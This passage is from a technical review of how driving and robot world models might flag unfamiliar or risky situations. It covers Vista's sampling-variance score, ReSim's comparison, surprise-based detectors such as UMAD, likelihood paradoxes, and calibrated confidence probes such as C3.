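| Latent number | Three futures for path A | Variance | Three futures for path B | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 | 0 | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.09 |
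| 3 | 0.0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.04 | −0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 4 | −0.3, 0.0, 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.5, 0.0, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Average variance | | 0.035 | | 0.1275 |
| Score R | | 0.966 | | 0.880 |

Path A gets the higher score because its futures agree more closely. Identical futures would score 1, and the score approaches 0 as they spread. The exponential puts the result on a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking. A score of 0.88 is not an 88% probability, even though probabilities use the same scale.

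All M samples come from the same trained weights, so the score measures sampling variance rather than disagreement between models. Gao and colleagues nevertheless call the samples an "ensemble".

### The evidence for the premise

The score is based on the assumption that a model generates more diverse futures in unfamiliar conditions. Gao and colleagues cite two earlier works for this, but both are about training simulated agents from videos of experts, and neither involves driving.

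Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) provide the closer match in *Diffusion Reward*. They trained a video model on expert performances of seven simulated robot-arm tasks, then gave it the opening frames of performances with different shares of random actions. On a standard measure of visual distance, the generated continuations differed from one another by 0.017 after expert behaviour, 0.037 after 25% random actions and 0.065 after 75%, then slightly less, 0.060, after entirely random actions. The trend supports the premise, although individual results varied so much that the ranges overlap.

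This probably doesn't carry over to roads. The experts in these tasks were scripts that did each task in much the same way every time, so a narrow spread of futures was a reasonable sign of familiarity. It would not be at a busy junction, where even a familiar scene can unfold in many ways. Huang and colleagues also found that the scale of their diversity measure varied greatly between tasks, partly because the objects and their movements differed, and they had to standardise it against expert videos. The same problem would arise for a monitor that used one fixed threshold for both motorways and market streets.

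They also tested expert videos of tasks the model had never seen. The reward based on diversity stayed close to its best value, while a reward based on likelihood dropped sharply. This is useful for training robots, since a robot can learn a new task from the old reward. But an alarm based on diversity would miss such tasks, because their novelty barely affected the spread of futures. In these experiments diversity seems to have tracked clumsy behaviour better than it tracked novelty.

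The other work, *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues, 2023), supports a different claim. It rewards an agent according to the likelihood that a video model assigns to the frame that actually came next. This measures surprise, which can be high or low regardless of how much the model's samples vary. The experiments include a good example of irrelevant novelty. The opponent never scored in the expert videos of the game Pong, so as soon as the opponent won a point, the reward became noisy and the agent's play became erratic. Masking the scoreboard made the learned play more stable.

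### The test on Waymo recordings

Gao and colleagues tested the score on 1,500 cases from Waymo's public driving data, which Vista was not trained on. They shifted the points of each human driver's path by random amounts, keeping the shifts consistent so that the path still looked like one a car could take. They then grouped the altered paths by their distance from the human one and found that the average score fell as the distance grew.

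A smaller experiment used commands instead of paths. The average score was 0.892 with the command that matched what the driver did and 0.878 with a random command. Converting these scores back through the formula gives average variances of roughly 0.114 and 0.130, a rise of 14%. If the random commands were drawn evenly from Vista's four, about a quarter of them matched the driver, so the difference between correct and incorrect commands may be somewhat larger, though still small.

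Both results are averages over many cases, but a monitor has to judge one case at a time. The average score can fall smoothly even when the scores of good and bad paths overlap almost completely. Gao and colleagues give no AUROC, miss rate or false-alarm rate. Distance from the human path is also only a rough measure of danger, since a path a metre to one side may be harmless on an empty road but fatal beside a cyclist. Gao and colleagues recognise this limitation and show a case in which the score ranks two actions sensibly and the distance does not.

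### The cost of repeated sampling

Gao and colleagues use five samples with ten denoising steps each, reasoning that a variance estimate does not require finished video. This takes 50 passes through the network, the same as one complete video. In their sensitivity analysis, five samples of five steps already gave a usable ranking. Doubling the steps per sample greatly increased the contrast between good and bad paths, while doubling the number of samples only made the estimates slightly more stable.

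Extra samples add little, probably because the score averages over a very large number of latent values, which cancels much of the random error. But five samples can easily miss a rare dangerous future. If one generated future in ten contains a collision, the chance that none of the five samples contains one is 0.9⁵, or 59%, and with ten samples it is still 35%.

The video model itself requires more computation. *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) describes a later model of similar size that needs two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor to generate a four-second video in 50 steps. At that rate, a score based on five samples of ten steps each would also take two minutes, during which a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 1.7 km. Five processors could generate the samples in parallel, but the ten steps of each sample have to run one after another, so the score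 would still take about 24 seconds, or 330 metres of road. Each further candidate path would need its own set of samples.

Gao and colleagues suggest faster sampling methods and smaller networks trained to copy large ones, which could shorten this a great deal. Such methods are usually designed to preserve image quality, but the score depends on the spread between samples, so engineers would have to test the score again after every speed-up. Gao and colleagues also warn that putting Vista directly into a vehicle could be unsafe because of its delay and its random outcomes. The same scene and plan give a slightly different score each time, so a scene near the threshold could trigger the alarm on one run and not on the next.

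### ReSim's comparison on 300 hard scenes

ReSim tested Vista's score on a harder task. Six of Vista's eight authors also worked on ReSim, so they are unlikely to have mishandled the older method, though they had a new one to promote.

The experiment used 300 scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores driving plans for recorded real-world scenes out of 100. In each scene, one of two driving policies, Transfuser or LTF, failed and the other succeeded. On their own, Transfuser scored 47.7 and LTF 47.2. Each selection method picked one of the two policies' plans in every scene. Always picking the better plan would have scored 94.2.

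ReSim's own method generates one video for each plan and does not use variance. A second network estimates from the video how well the car drove. Yang and colleagues trained this network in the CARLA simulator, which deducts points for collisions, traffic-light violations, leaving the road and driving unreasonably slowly.

Choosing between the policies by coin flip would score 47.45 on average, 46.75 points below the perfect chooser. The last column below gives the share of that gap each method closes. For Vista's score, it is (59.2 − 47.45)/46.75, or 25%.

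| Method | NAVSIM score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 47.45 | 0% |
| Choosing by Vista's score | 59.2 | 25% |
| Averaging the two plans | 66.8 | 41% |
| ReSim, video model trained without simulator data | 69.7 | 48% |
| ReSim | 74.1 | 57% |
| Perfect chooser | 94.2 | 100% |

The two policies' scores add up to 94.9 and the better plan in each scene averages 94.2, so the worse plan averages only 0.7. If the mistakes fell evenly across the scenes, Vista's score picked the right plan in about 63% of them and ReSim's reward in about 79%. With 300 scenes, guessing would rarely do better than 56%, so Vista's score carries some information, though it chose the failing plan in more than a third of the scenes.

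The most damaging comparison is with averaging the two plans, which takes only a few additions to compute, needs no video model, and beat Vista's score by 7.6 points. Averaging has its own weakness at a fork, but a safeguard that needs a 2.5-billion-parameter network should at least outperform it.

### Why variance is a weak guide to danger

Sampling variance mostly reflects the spread the model learned from its data, so it estimates aleatoric uncertainty and reveals little about what the model has not learned. Gao and colleagues describe computing the score from a single past frame, which does not show how fast other cars are moving. Part of the spread may therefore come from uncertainty about motion, which two more frames would remove.

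In ReSim's test, both plans start from the same scene, so much of this ordinary spread affects them equally and cancels out in the comparison. It would not cancel out for a monitor, which has to apply one threshold to scenes as different as an empty road and a crowded junction. The test that gave 63% accuracy was therefore easier in this respect than a monitor's task.

Even within one scene, the plan with the most predictable future need not be the best. If a car waits behind a parked lorry, its view is almost certain to stay the same. Pulling out may be the correct choice, but it reveals a hidden street that the model has to generate. Escontrela and colleagues warn that, where the training data contain randomness, an agent trained with their method may seek out states that minimise the model's uncertainty, even if those states are poor choices. At full frame rate, their video model assigned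 high likelihood to a robot standing still, and the trained robots rarely moved.

The formula also gives every part of the picture the same weight. Suppose a child takes up 1% of the latent values, with a variance of 1 because the child may or may not run into the road, and the rest of the picture has a variance of 0.1. The average is then 0.109. A scene with no child and a variance of 0.11 throughout, perhaps from moving leaves, would get a lower score. Gao and colleagues gave moving regions extra weight when training Vista, because such regions fill only a small part of most driving footage, but the formula does not weight them more heavily.

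### Safe futures for dangerous actions

A more serious problem is that every sampled future may show a safe outcome even when the action is unsafe. In one example, Gao and colleagues made the car drive on at a crossroads where another car was passing, and in Vista's video the other car stopped and waited. They present this as evidence that Vista can predict the consequences of abnormal actions. A real driver might have stopped, or might not have noticed in time.

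Such a video is likely because of patterns in the training data. Suppose the data contain 1,000 encounters at a crossroads. In 500 the other driver gives way and the recorded car goes ahead, and in the other 500 the other driver keeps going and the recorded car waits. A model that learns this pattern perfectly will show the other car stopping whenever the input action is to go ahead. All five samples will agree, so the variance will be close to zero and the score close to 1. Yet in half of these encounters, a policy that goes ahead without looking would meet a car that keeps going.

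More recordings of careful drivers would only strengthen the pattern. Even if the earlier frames show that the other car is not slowing down, the training data contain few examples of such frames combined with the action, so the model may not predict a crash. Yang and colleagues write that training only on expert driving leads to "consistently safe yet inaccurate imaginations".

Vista sometimes does not carry out the requested action. Yang and colleagues show it failing to follow a steering command that should have taken the car off the road, although Gao and colleagues show another case in which it drives into the bushes as instructed. Yang and colleagues also measured how far the path in a generated video deviated from the requested one. On recorded human paths from Waymo, Vista scored 1.89 and ReSim 0.86, while real footage of the correct path scored 0.58 because the measurement is imperfect.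 When the generated video shows a different manoeuvre from the one the policy planned, its variance is weak evidence about the plan. This may be why Yang and colleagues conclude that uncertainty-based scores such as Vista's work poorly for off-route actions.

To add the missing accidents, they trained ReSim on 88,000 clips from the CARLA simulator, along with about four million clips of ordinary driving from the web and 85,000 from NAVSIM. In roughly half of the CARLA clips, an expert program drove for one second, then a reckless one drove for four, turning hard, forcing lane changes or accelerating into the car ahead.

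Simulated data raised ReSim's result from 69.7 to 74.1, but 10.5 points of its 14.9-point lead over Vista were there without that data. The comparison cannot isolate one cause, because the two video models differ in other ways and the network that judges the videos had learned from simulated accidents in both versions of ReSim. It does suggest that judging what happens in a generated future is more useful than measuring how much several futures differ. But a network that judges videos still depends on the video it receives, so a plan gets a good score if the other car wrongly stops in the video. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that ReSim may hallucinate in complex scenes with several road users.

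### The missing test with unfamiliar scenes

All these driving tests rate actions. The Waymo test keeps the scene the same while the path gets worse, and the NAVSIM test compares two plans in one scene. An unfamiliar-scene monitor instead receives one plan from the policy and must decide whether the policy can handle the scene. The premise that unfamiliar conditions make the sampled futures more diverse covers both strange actions and strange scenes, but Gao and colleagues tested it only for actions.

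Researchers could test the score directly by computing it for the human driver's path in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, then reporting AUROC and FPR95. They would need to match the two groups for traffic, since otherwise the score might only separate busy roads from quiet ones. They would also need to define "unfamiliar" by the policy's training data, not Vista's.

Suitable recordings already exist in CODA, a collection of rare and difficult road situations. Gao and colleagues used scenes from it when evaluating Vista, but only to ask human viewers which model's videos looked better and moved more plausibly.

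## Comparing the predicted future with what the cameras then show

Vista's score uses only the model's own samples, whereas surprise compares the prediction with the sensor data that arrive later. Surprise can therefore reveal a mistake shared by every sample or by every model in an ensemble, which sampling variance and ensemble disagreement cannot detect. If all of Vista's futures show another car stopping at a crossroads but the car keeps going, the variance is close to zero and the surprise is large.

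Engineers can measure the mismatch between images, between latents or in terms of probability. Reconstruction error compares images. If oᵢ is the i-th of N recorded pixel values and ôᵢ is the predicted value, a common version is

E = (1/N) Σᵢ (oᵢ − ôᵢ)²

The individual terms also show where in the picture the prediction went wrong. Latent distance compares the encoded scenes instead, so it misses anything the encoder leaves out. Negative log-likelihood, −log p(o), is high when the model gave the recorded observation a low probability. For a single number with a normal prediction of variance σ², it is

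−log p(o) = (o − ô)²/(2σ²) + ½ log(2πσ²)

Suppose another car ends up 2 metres from its predicted position. The surprise is 2.92 if the prediction's variance was 1 and 2.24 if it was 9, because an error of that size is more likely under the vaguer prediction. If the car ends up exactly where predicted, the vaguer prediction gives the higher surprise, 2.02 compared with 0.92.

### Which part of a world model yields which signal

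*Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues, 2023) divides a world model into an encoder, a decoder and a transition model, which predicts the next latent from the current one and the planned action. It then matches these parts to existing ways of detecting anomalies, as the table shows in simplified form.

| Part of the world model | Signal | What it mainly detects |
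|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder | Difference between the current image and its reconstruction | New surroundings, strange objects, familiar objects in odd places |
| Transition model and decoder | Difference between a predicted image and the later camera image | Unusual behaviour over several frames |
| Encoder alone | Distance between the scene's latent and those of normal scenes | New surroundings, such as different weather |

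One model, trained on one set of normal driving, could supply all these signals at once. But the overview is a proposal without experiments, and it leaves out sensor faults. Bogdoll and colleagues also warn that a well-trained encoder and decoder can reconstruct things they have never seen, in which case a strange object produces no error. The cause of a high score is also unclear, because a latent far from the normal ones may mean snow or one very large unknown object, which call for different fallbacks.

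### UMAD and its test on strange objects

To test such a monitor, researchers need to know what its training data contained. A large collection of real driving will include some stray dogs and lost cargo that nobody labelled, and a model may learn to treat them as normal. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024) therefore built their benchmark, *AnoVox*, in the CARLA simulator. They define normality by the training data: the car, its sensors and driving style, the towns and weather, and the other road users and how they move.

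AnoVox includes 178 anomalous objects, among them 33 animals, 53 household items and 67 oddities such as statues and Pokémon. Each scenario lasts 20 seconds, or 200 frames. The car gets only green lights so that it reaches the object in time, and the software diverts other traffic that would get stuck behind it. The only behavioural anomaly is a car in front that brakes suddenly. AnoVox is therefore mostly a test of strange objects and provides little evidence about ordinary things in unusual combinations.

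*UMAD* (Bogdoll, Ollick and colleagues, 2024) tests a detector built on MUVO, a world model that the same research group in Karlsruhe had trained on normal driving in the CARLA simulator. MUVO takes camera images, lidar data and the car's actions, and generates an image that UMAD compares with the real one. The paper calls this image a reconstruction, but the thesis behind it, *Camera-based Anomaly Detection with Generative World Models* (Ollick, 2024), explains that the image comes from a latent state the transition model predicted before the new frame arrived, so the comparison measures how far the real frame departs from the prediction.

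UMAD can compare the predicted image with the camera image pixel by pixel, by local structure, or by perceptual difference. For the perceptual difference, it passes both images through a network trained on photographs and compares the extracted features. Another network then divides the camera image into masks, ideally one for each object, and UMAD gives every pixel in a mask the mask's average score. This helps show the outline of an object the car must avoid.

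The test used 16 scenarios with static objects. Ollick took one frame per second, which gave about 300 images. The baseline was MNAD, an older image-reconstruction method designed for surveillance video. The figures below are percentages calculated over pixels rather than whole scenes, so an FPR95 of 50 means false alarms on half of the normal pixels.

| Method and image comparison | Source of the masks | FPR95 | AUROC |
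|---|---|---|---|
| MNAD, squared error | None | 89.61 | 61.96 |
| UMAD, squared error | None | 78.49 | 60.68 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | None | 32.91 | 79.51 |
| UMAD, four measures combined | U2Seg, trained without human labels | 56.54 | 65.13 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | SAM, trained with labels | 42.32 | 71.88 |
| UMAD, perceptual difference | The simulator's own object map | 16.93 | 83.18 |

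Bogdoll and colleagues summarise the result as an FPR95 reduction of 36.90%. This reduction is relative, as FPR95 fell from 89.61% to 56.54%, or by 33.07 percentage points. At the threshold that detects 95% of anomalous pixels, UMAD still flags more than half of the normal pixels. The best result, 16.93%, requires an object map that real cars don't have.

The masks from U2Seg raised FPR95, which was 32.91% without them. U2Seg sometimes merges two cars into one mask or splits the road into several, so averaging can hide a strange object in a normal region. But the masks improved average precision for the perceptual difference from 10.86% to 18.88%. Average precision summarises how many of the flagged pixels belong to strange objects.

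It isn't clear how much of the gain over MNAD comes from predicting the world. With the same squared error and no masks, UMAD had a better FPR95 but a slightly worse AUROC. MUVO was also trained on about 100 times as many frames as MNAD, because the researchers cut MNAD's training set to 2,725 images to prevent overfitting. The large improvement came from changing how UMAD compares the images. The perceptual difference uses a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, so part of the detector's performance probably comes from outside the world model.

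UMAD can also compare MUVO's successive predictions of the same moment with each other instead of with the camera image. Even with the simulator's object map, this method had an AUROC of 49%, no better than chance, so the comparison with the camera was essential, at least for static objects.

In practice, an engineer has to choose the threshold before seeing any strange objects. Ollick tried this by setting the threshold so that 80% of scores from normal driving fell below it. With all five measures combined and the simulator's object map, UMAD flagged about a third of the normal pixels, and only about one in 18 flagged pixels belonged to a strange object.

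### Dropping the sensors that cause surprise

Surprise may be more useful for sensor faults, which the 2023 overview set aside. Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use it to decide which inputs a driving policy should ignore. Their policy works from the latents of DreamerV3, a world model that first predicts a distribution over the next latent z from its memory h of the past, then revises that distribution using the new observation x. Surprise is the size of the revision, measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

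S = KL[q(z | h, x) ‖ p(z | h)]

Suppose z records only whether the lane ahead is clear, and the model predicts a 90% chance that it is. S is 0.01 if the new image lowers that chance to 85%, and 1.76 if the image lowers it to 10%.

With several inputs, the algorithm computes S for each one alone and sorts them from most to least surprising. It then masks them one after another in that order, recomputes S each time, and gives the policy the latent with the lowest S. This takes ten evaluations for five inputs, compared with 32 for searching every subset. Missing inputs would normally raise S, so Zollicoffer and colleagues mask random inputs during training.

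Zollicoffer and colleagues tested their method in CARLA on a stop sign, a right turn and a four-lane road, and corrupted up to five inputs with random pixel noise, glare, jitter in brightness and contrast, or delayed frames. They compared it with the unmodified agent, an agent also trained on noisy images, and an agent trained with hidden inputs that could not choose which inputs to ignore. They report that their method kept the highest rewards across tasks as more inputs failed, and roughly matched the noise-trained agent on the type of noise that agent had trained on. The unmodified agent's reward often fell to zero or below. Delayed frames hurt every method, perhaps because an old frame still looks like a plausible road.

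These conditions were favourable because at least one input always stayed clean, and several inputs were bird's-eye maps that the simulator draws, including one that shows all available information about the scene. Losing the camera affects a car much less if it still has such a map.

With a single camera, the policy instead ignores any frame whose reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above its normal average, and acts on the world model's prediction. Zollicoffer and colleagues found that this method scored higher than the unmodified agent, a standard noise filter and another world model designed to ignore distractions under all five corruptions on the four-lane road. They also tried replacing reconstruction error with S, or with a classifier trained to recognise random pixel noise. The table gives the average reward when 75% of the frames were corrupted.

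| Reason for rejecting a frame | Pixel noise | Colour fringing | Jitter | Glare | Blocked view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise S | 242 | 106 | 72 | 100 | 276 |
| Trained classifier | 572 | −188 | −466 | −578 | 484 |

The classifier was better at the fault it was trained on and at blocked views, but did badly on the other three. Surprise gave a positive average reward for every fault while needing no examples of any of them, which is the main reason to want such a signal. But the results varied a lot, and for surprise the spread was larger than the average in all five columns.

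A reward also doesn't measure how often the method rejected a good frame. Dropping a surprising input can help when the surprise comes from noise, but it can be the wrong response to a real event. If a child runs into the road, the camera and the lidar both show the child, so both produce high surprise. Dropping them lowers S, which falls to zero when an input carries no information, because the prediction then stays unchanged. Engineers can stop the algorithm from dropping certain essential sensors, but it still can't distinguish a faulty camera from a real but surprising event. A safer design might treat high surprise in one sensor as a fault and high surprise in all of them as a reason to slow down. Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest pulling over as a possible response, but their experiments measure how well the agent performs when it keeps going.

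### The cost of waiting for the outcome

Comparing a prediction with what the cameras then show can reveal an unexpected event only after it has happened. At 50 km/h, a car travels 6.9 metres during a 0.5-second wait to check a prediction. Braking at 8 metres per second squared, it needs about 12.1 metres to stop. If an obstacle appears at exactly that distance, the car stops just in time if it brakes immediately. If it brakes after the half-second wait, only 5.1 metres remain, and it hits the obstacle at about 38 km/h.

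One reply is to make predictions continuously. At ten frames per second, the monitor can compare each new frame with a prediction made half a second earlier, and an object that appears suddenly causes a mismatch in the first frame that shows it. The delay is then at most a tenth of a second, in which the car travels 1.4 metres, plus computing time. Ollick found that predictions made a second earlier worked almost as well as fresh ones. With the perceptual difference and the simulator's object map, FPR95 rose from 16.93% to 17.99%.

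Comparing predictions with later images doesn't help when the danger is already in the scene but nothing unexpected has happened yet. A policy may misjudge a parked lorry with its ramp down while the images still match the predictions, and surprise rises only once the car moves in a way the model did not predict. Noise adds to the delay, because averaging over several frames to avoid false alarms means waiting for those frames. The variance between predicted futures can be computed without this wait, which is its main advantage over surprise.

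Surprise is more useful when unfamiliar conditions last. Spray on the lens or a long stretch of roadworks might cause poor predictions for many seconds before the policy makes a dangerous mistake, so an alarm raised after the first bad prediction can still come before a crash.

### Busy scenes and ordinary surprises

Busy but familiar scenes also cause surprise. If p is the true distribution of outcomes and q is the model's, the average surprise is

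−Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q)

The first term on the right is the entropy of the world, which is aleatoric. The second comes from the model's errors and is zero when q equals p. An alarm based on total surprise adds the two, as total variance did for the ensemble.

An obvious remedy is to subtract the entropy of q, which is the average surprise implied by the model's own prediction. Suppose a familiar junction has eight equally likely outcomes. The surprise is log 8, or 2.08, whichever occurs, and the entropy is also 2.08, so the excess is 0. In an unfamiliar scene, the model might give 85% to one outcome and 15% to another, and the second occurs. The surprise is only 1.90, less than at the junction, but the entropy is 0.42, so the excess is 1.47. The subtraction correctly ranks the unfamiliar scene above the junction. It fails when the model's prediction for an unfamiliar scene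 is vague, because the entropy is then high and the excess is small for almost any outcome. Ensembles fail in the same way when all their models are uncertain.

Driving experiments confirm this problem. In De Vita and colleagues' test on the *Shifts* recordings, the raw prediction error was barely better than chance at detecting unfamiliar traffic. In UMAD's tests, MUVO sometimes left ordinary cars and cyclists out of its images, and UMAD flagged them as strange. When Ollick kept only the highest-scoring object in each image, that object was often normal, and FPR95 rose to 88.49% even with the simulator's object map.

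A better world model would draw the cyclists and remove those false alarms, which is why Bogdoll and colleagues want to try a newer one. But UMAD also detects a statue in the road because MUVO fails to draw it. A stronger model, given a frame that shows the statue, could include it in its prediction of the next frame, which would remove both the error and the alarm. Better thresholds, including those with a statistical guarantee, can limit false alarms but cannot detect an object that no longer causes a prediction error.

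### When unfamiliar images look more likely

Negative log-likelihood can fail to flag unfamiliar images, even though they ought to have a low probability. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained several kinds of generative model on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed the likelihood of photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The house numbers received higher likelihoods than the animals and vehicles, so a surprise alarm would have rated them as more normal. When models were trained on house numbers instead, the animals and vehicles received lower likelihoods.

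The usual explanation involves typical sets. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers. Imagine a model in which each number independently follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The log-density of an image x is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared values:

log p(x) = c − ½ Σ xᵢ²

The single most likely image has every value at 0, which is a uniform grey. The model would almost never generate it, because the squared values of a random image add up to nearly 3,072 and rarely differ from that total by more than a few hundred. Images in this narrow range form the typical set. The grey image is far outside it, even though its log-density is about 1,536 higher than a typical image's.

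Smoother images can also receive a higher log-density than the training images. If unfamiliar images have the same mean but half the standard deviation, their sum of squares is about 768 and their log-density is about 1,152 higher. Similarly, in Nalisnick and colleagues' data, the house numbers had an average colour close to that of CIFAR-10 but varied less. On the road, thick fog or a camera that has gone dark might produce such images. They contain little detail and are easy to predict, so a monitor that reacts only to high surprise could miss them.

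If typical sets are the explanation, the monitor should also raise an alarm when surprise, −log p(x), is too low. It would do so whenever |−log p(x) − H| exceeds a threshold, where H is the average surprise on familiar data. Nalisnick and colleagues proposed a test of this kind in 2019, and it worked much better on groups of images than on single ones. A car records many frames, but consecutive ones are so similar that they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent images.

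Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a different remedy. They train a second model on images that they have corrupted with random changes. The corruption destroys most of the meaningful content, so this model learns mainly the background statistics, such as how smooth the images are. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

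LLR(x) = log p_full(x) − log p_background(x)

Suppose an ordinary busy street has a log-likelihood of −5,000 under the full model and −5,400 under the background model, while a foggy street with a strange object has −3,000 and −3,100. The foggy street scores as more familiar under the full model alone. Subtracting the background value gives the log of the likelihood ratio, which is 400 for the ordinary street and 100 for the foggy one, so the foggy street now scores as less familiar. In one published test of this method, with clothing as the familiar images and handwritten digits as the unfamiliar ones, using the ratio instead of the likelihood alone raised AUROC from 0.089 to 0.994.

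The ratio also helps with busy scenes, which are hard for both models to predict. But it depends on the kind of corruption the engineer chooses, and it cancels out unfamiliar backgrounds by design. Ignoring the background is reasonable for telling digits from clothing, but a flooded road or fresh snow is a change in the background that a car's monitor may need to detect.

Researchers still disagree about the cause. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath argued in 2021 that the high likelihoods come from errors in the trained models, not from typical sets. They reasoned that photographs of animals and of house numbers hardly overlap, so an accurate model of the first would give the second almost no density. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, point out that a region can have a very high density and still contain almost no probability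 if it is thin enough. They combine the likelihood with an estimate of the number of independent directions in which the model's data vary around the image, and flag the image if that number is small, even when the likelihood is high.

These remedies work on many of the standard pairs of image sets, but those sets consist mostly of small, separate pictures. A driving model computes the likelihood of the next frame given the previous ones, so its developers would have to show that a remedy also works for video, both in fog and darkness and when strange objects appear.

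## Video models trained to report their own confidence

A monitor can compute surprise only after the sensors have recorded the outcome, and Vista's variance score takes many passes through a large network. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (Mei, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents C3, a method that avoids both the wait and the repeated sampling. C3 adds a second network to a video model and trains it to predict where the generated video will be wrong. It needs only one generated video to produce a confidence for every small part of every frame.

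Researchers at Princeton University built C3 for robot arms. Their video model takes camera images and the arm's planned movements and generates latents of the video that should follow. Vista performs the same task with a car's planned path in place of the arm's movements.

### How the probe learns to forecast errors

The second network is a probe that reads the internal features in the video model's next-to-last layer. It also receives the planned action and, in the most flexible version, a tolerance ε. Let x̂ be one number in the generated latent video and x the matching number in the encoded recording of what happened. The label y is 1 if |x̂ − x| ≤ ε and 0 otherwise, and the probe outputs q, its estimate of the probability that y is 1. The labels can be computed automatically from the recordings. *MEND* (2026) computes a confidence from the predicted latent itself, without accuracy labels.

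The training program penalises the probe by its Brier score, (q − y)². If a part of the video is accurate with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The probe can change only the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p, so reporting too much or too little confidence raises the expected penalty. The table shows this for a part of the video that is accurate 70% of the time. It also compares the Brier score with the absolute difference between q and y, a penalty that looks just as reasonable.

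| Stated confidence q | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the true probability is 0.7, the expected Brier score is lowest when the probe outputs 0.7. The expected absolute difference is lowest at 1, so it would train the probe to output full confidence in something that is wrong three times in ten. Statisticians call a penalty strictly proper if only the true probability minimises its expected value. Cross-entropy, the usual penalty for classifiers, and the Brier score are both strictly proper, and Mei and colleagues found almost the same calibration with either.

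This argument concerns averages over the training data. In a scene unlike any recording, training doesn't determine q, just as it doesn't determine the path a driving policy would take. Mei and colleagues acknowledge that the theoretical guarantee holds only within the training distribution, and the survey *Robotic Video World Models* (2026) raises the same limitation.

Even a perfect probe would not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. If a car ahead is equally likely to turn left or right at a familiar fork, the correct confidence for the parts of the frame that show the car is about 50%, however much data the probe was trained on. In the robot videos, the probe also gave low confidence to areas hidden behind the arm, where the model lacks the information to predict accurately.

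### Calibration on familiar and unfamiliar robot scenes

To measure calibration, Mei and colleagues sort the probe's outputs into 20 bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its predictions that were accurate. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin, and the maximum calibration error is the largest gap.

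C3 was tested on two public collections of robot recordings. On 110 recordings from Bridge, made with one type of arm in 24 environments, the plotted calibration errors were low for all three versions of the probe. The version trained for a single tolerance did best, while the one that accepts any tolerance was underconfident when the tolerance was very strict. On 83 recordings from DROID, which has another type of arm, more varied tasks and several cameras, the expected calibration error was 0.073 and the maximum was 0.174.

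Calibration also depended on how the model generated its output. When the researchers produced the confidence maps with diffusion forcing, which gives each frame its own noise level, the expected error rose to about 0.33.

The test on unfamiliar scenes used 50 runs with a real robot arm in a toy kitchen. Each group of ten runs changed one thing: the background objects, the lighting colour, the amount of clutter, the object to be grasped, or the look of the gripper, which had things such as a towel or a soft toy tied to it. The expected calibration error was 0.100 and the maximum calibration error was 0.171. Under extreme lighting, the video model recoloured the scene to look more like its training data, and the probe marked the recoloured regions as unreliable.

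The calibration error stayed small in conditions the theoretical guarantee does not cover, which is encouraging. Mei and colleagues call this effective out-of-distribution detection, but they report no AUROC, miss rate or false-alarm rate. A probe can be well calibrated without being able to detect unfamiliar scenes. If 80% of the latent values were accurate in both familiar and unfamiliar scenes, a probe that always output 0.8 would have a calibration error of zero and an AUROC of 0.5.

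The probe does better than a constant, but not by much. On Bridge, the correlation between its confidence and the size of the error was −0.37 for the single-tolerance version and −0.17 for the adjustable one. On DROID, the adjustable version's correlation was −0.15.

A low average can also hide a serious local mistake. Suppose 1% of the latent values depict a pedestrian, and the probe gives them 95% confidence when only 20% are accurate. If those values have their own bin and everything else is perfectly calibrated, the expected calibration error is 0.01 × (0.95 − 0.20) = 0.0075. That is about a tenth of the error measured on DROID, even though the probe is badly overconfident about the most important thing in the scene.

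Mei and colleagues also compared C3 with the variance between several videos from the same model, which is essentially Vista's signal. The variance had a correlation of 0.42 with the error, compared with −0.36 for C3, which is negative because C3 reports confidence instead of uncertainty. The variance was slightly more informative, but C3 needs less computation.

In *ConfAL-WM*, a separate group (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also added little to the model's size, attaching a C3-style probe with 8.2 million parameters to a robot world model with 2.33 billion, an increase of less than 0.4%. They used the probe to find the simulated tasks on which the world model was weakest, gave those tasks a larger share of the new training data, and report that this improved the videos. A car manufacturer could use the same method to choose which roads to record. However, the probe first learned from 6,248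 recordings of the new tasks, so the study did not test it on scenes for which it had no examples.

### S-QUBED and the ambiguous prompt

S-QUBED, an earlier Princeton method introduced in *How Confident are Video Models?* (Mei, Shorinwa and Majumdar, 2025), does try to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, for models that generate video from text. It first uses a language model to turn the user's prompt into ten more detailed ones. Their spread measures how ambiguous the request is, since "a cat doing something" leads to much more varied prompts than "a cat napping". The video model then generates ten videos from each detailed prompt, and the spread among videos from the same prompt is meant to measure missing knowledge. For example, a model trained only on cats and dogs might generate a different odd animal each time it is given a precise request for a roaring lion. The correlation between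 higher total uncertainty and less accurate videos was significant at the 99% level on one of two video collections, but only at the 89.9% level on the other.

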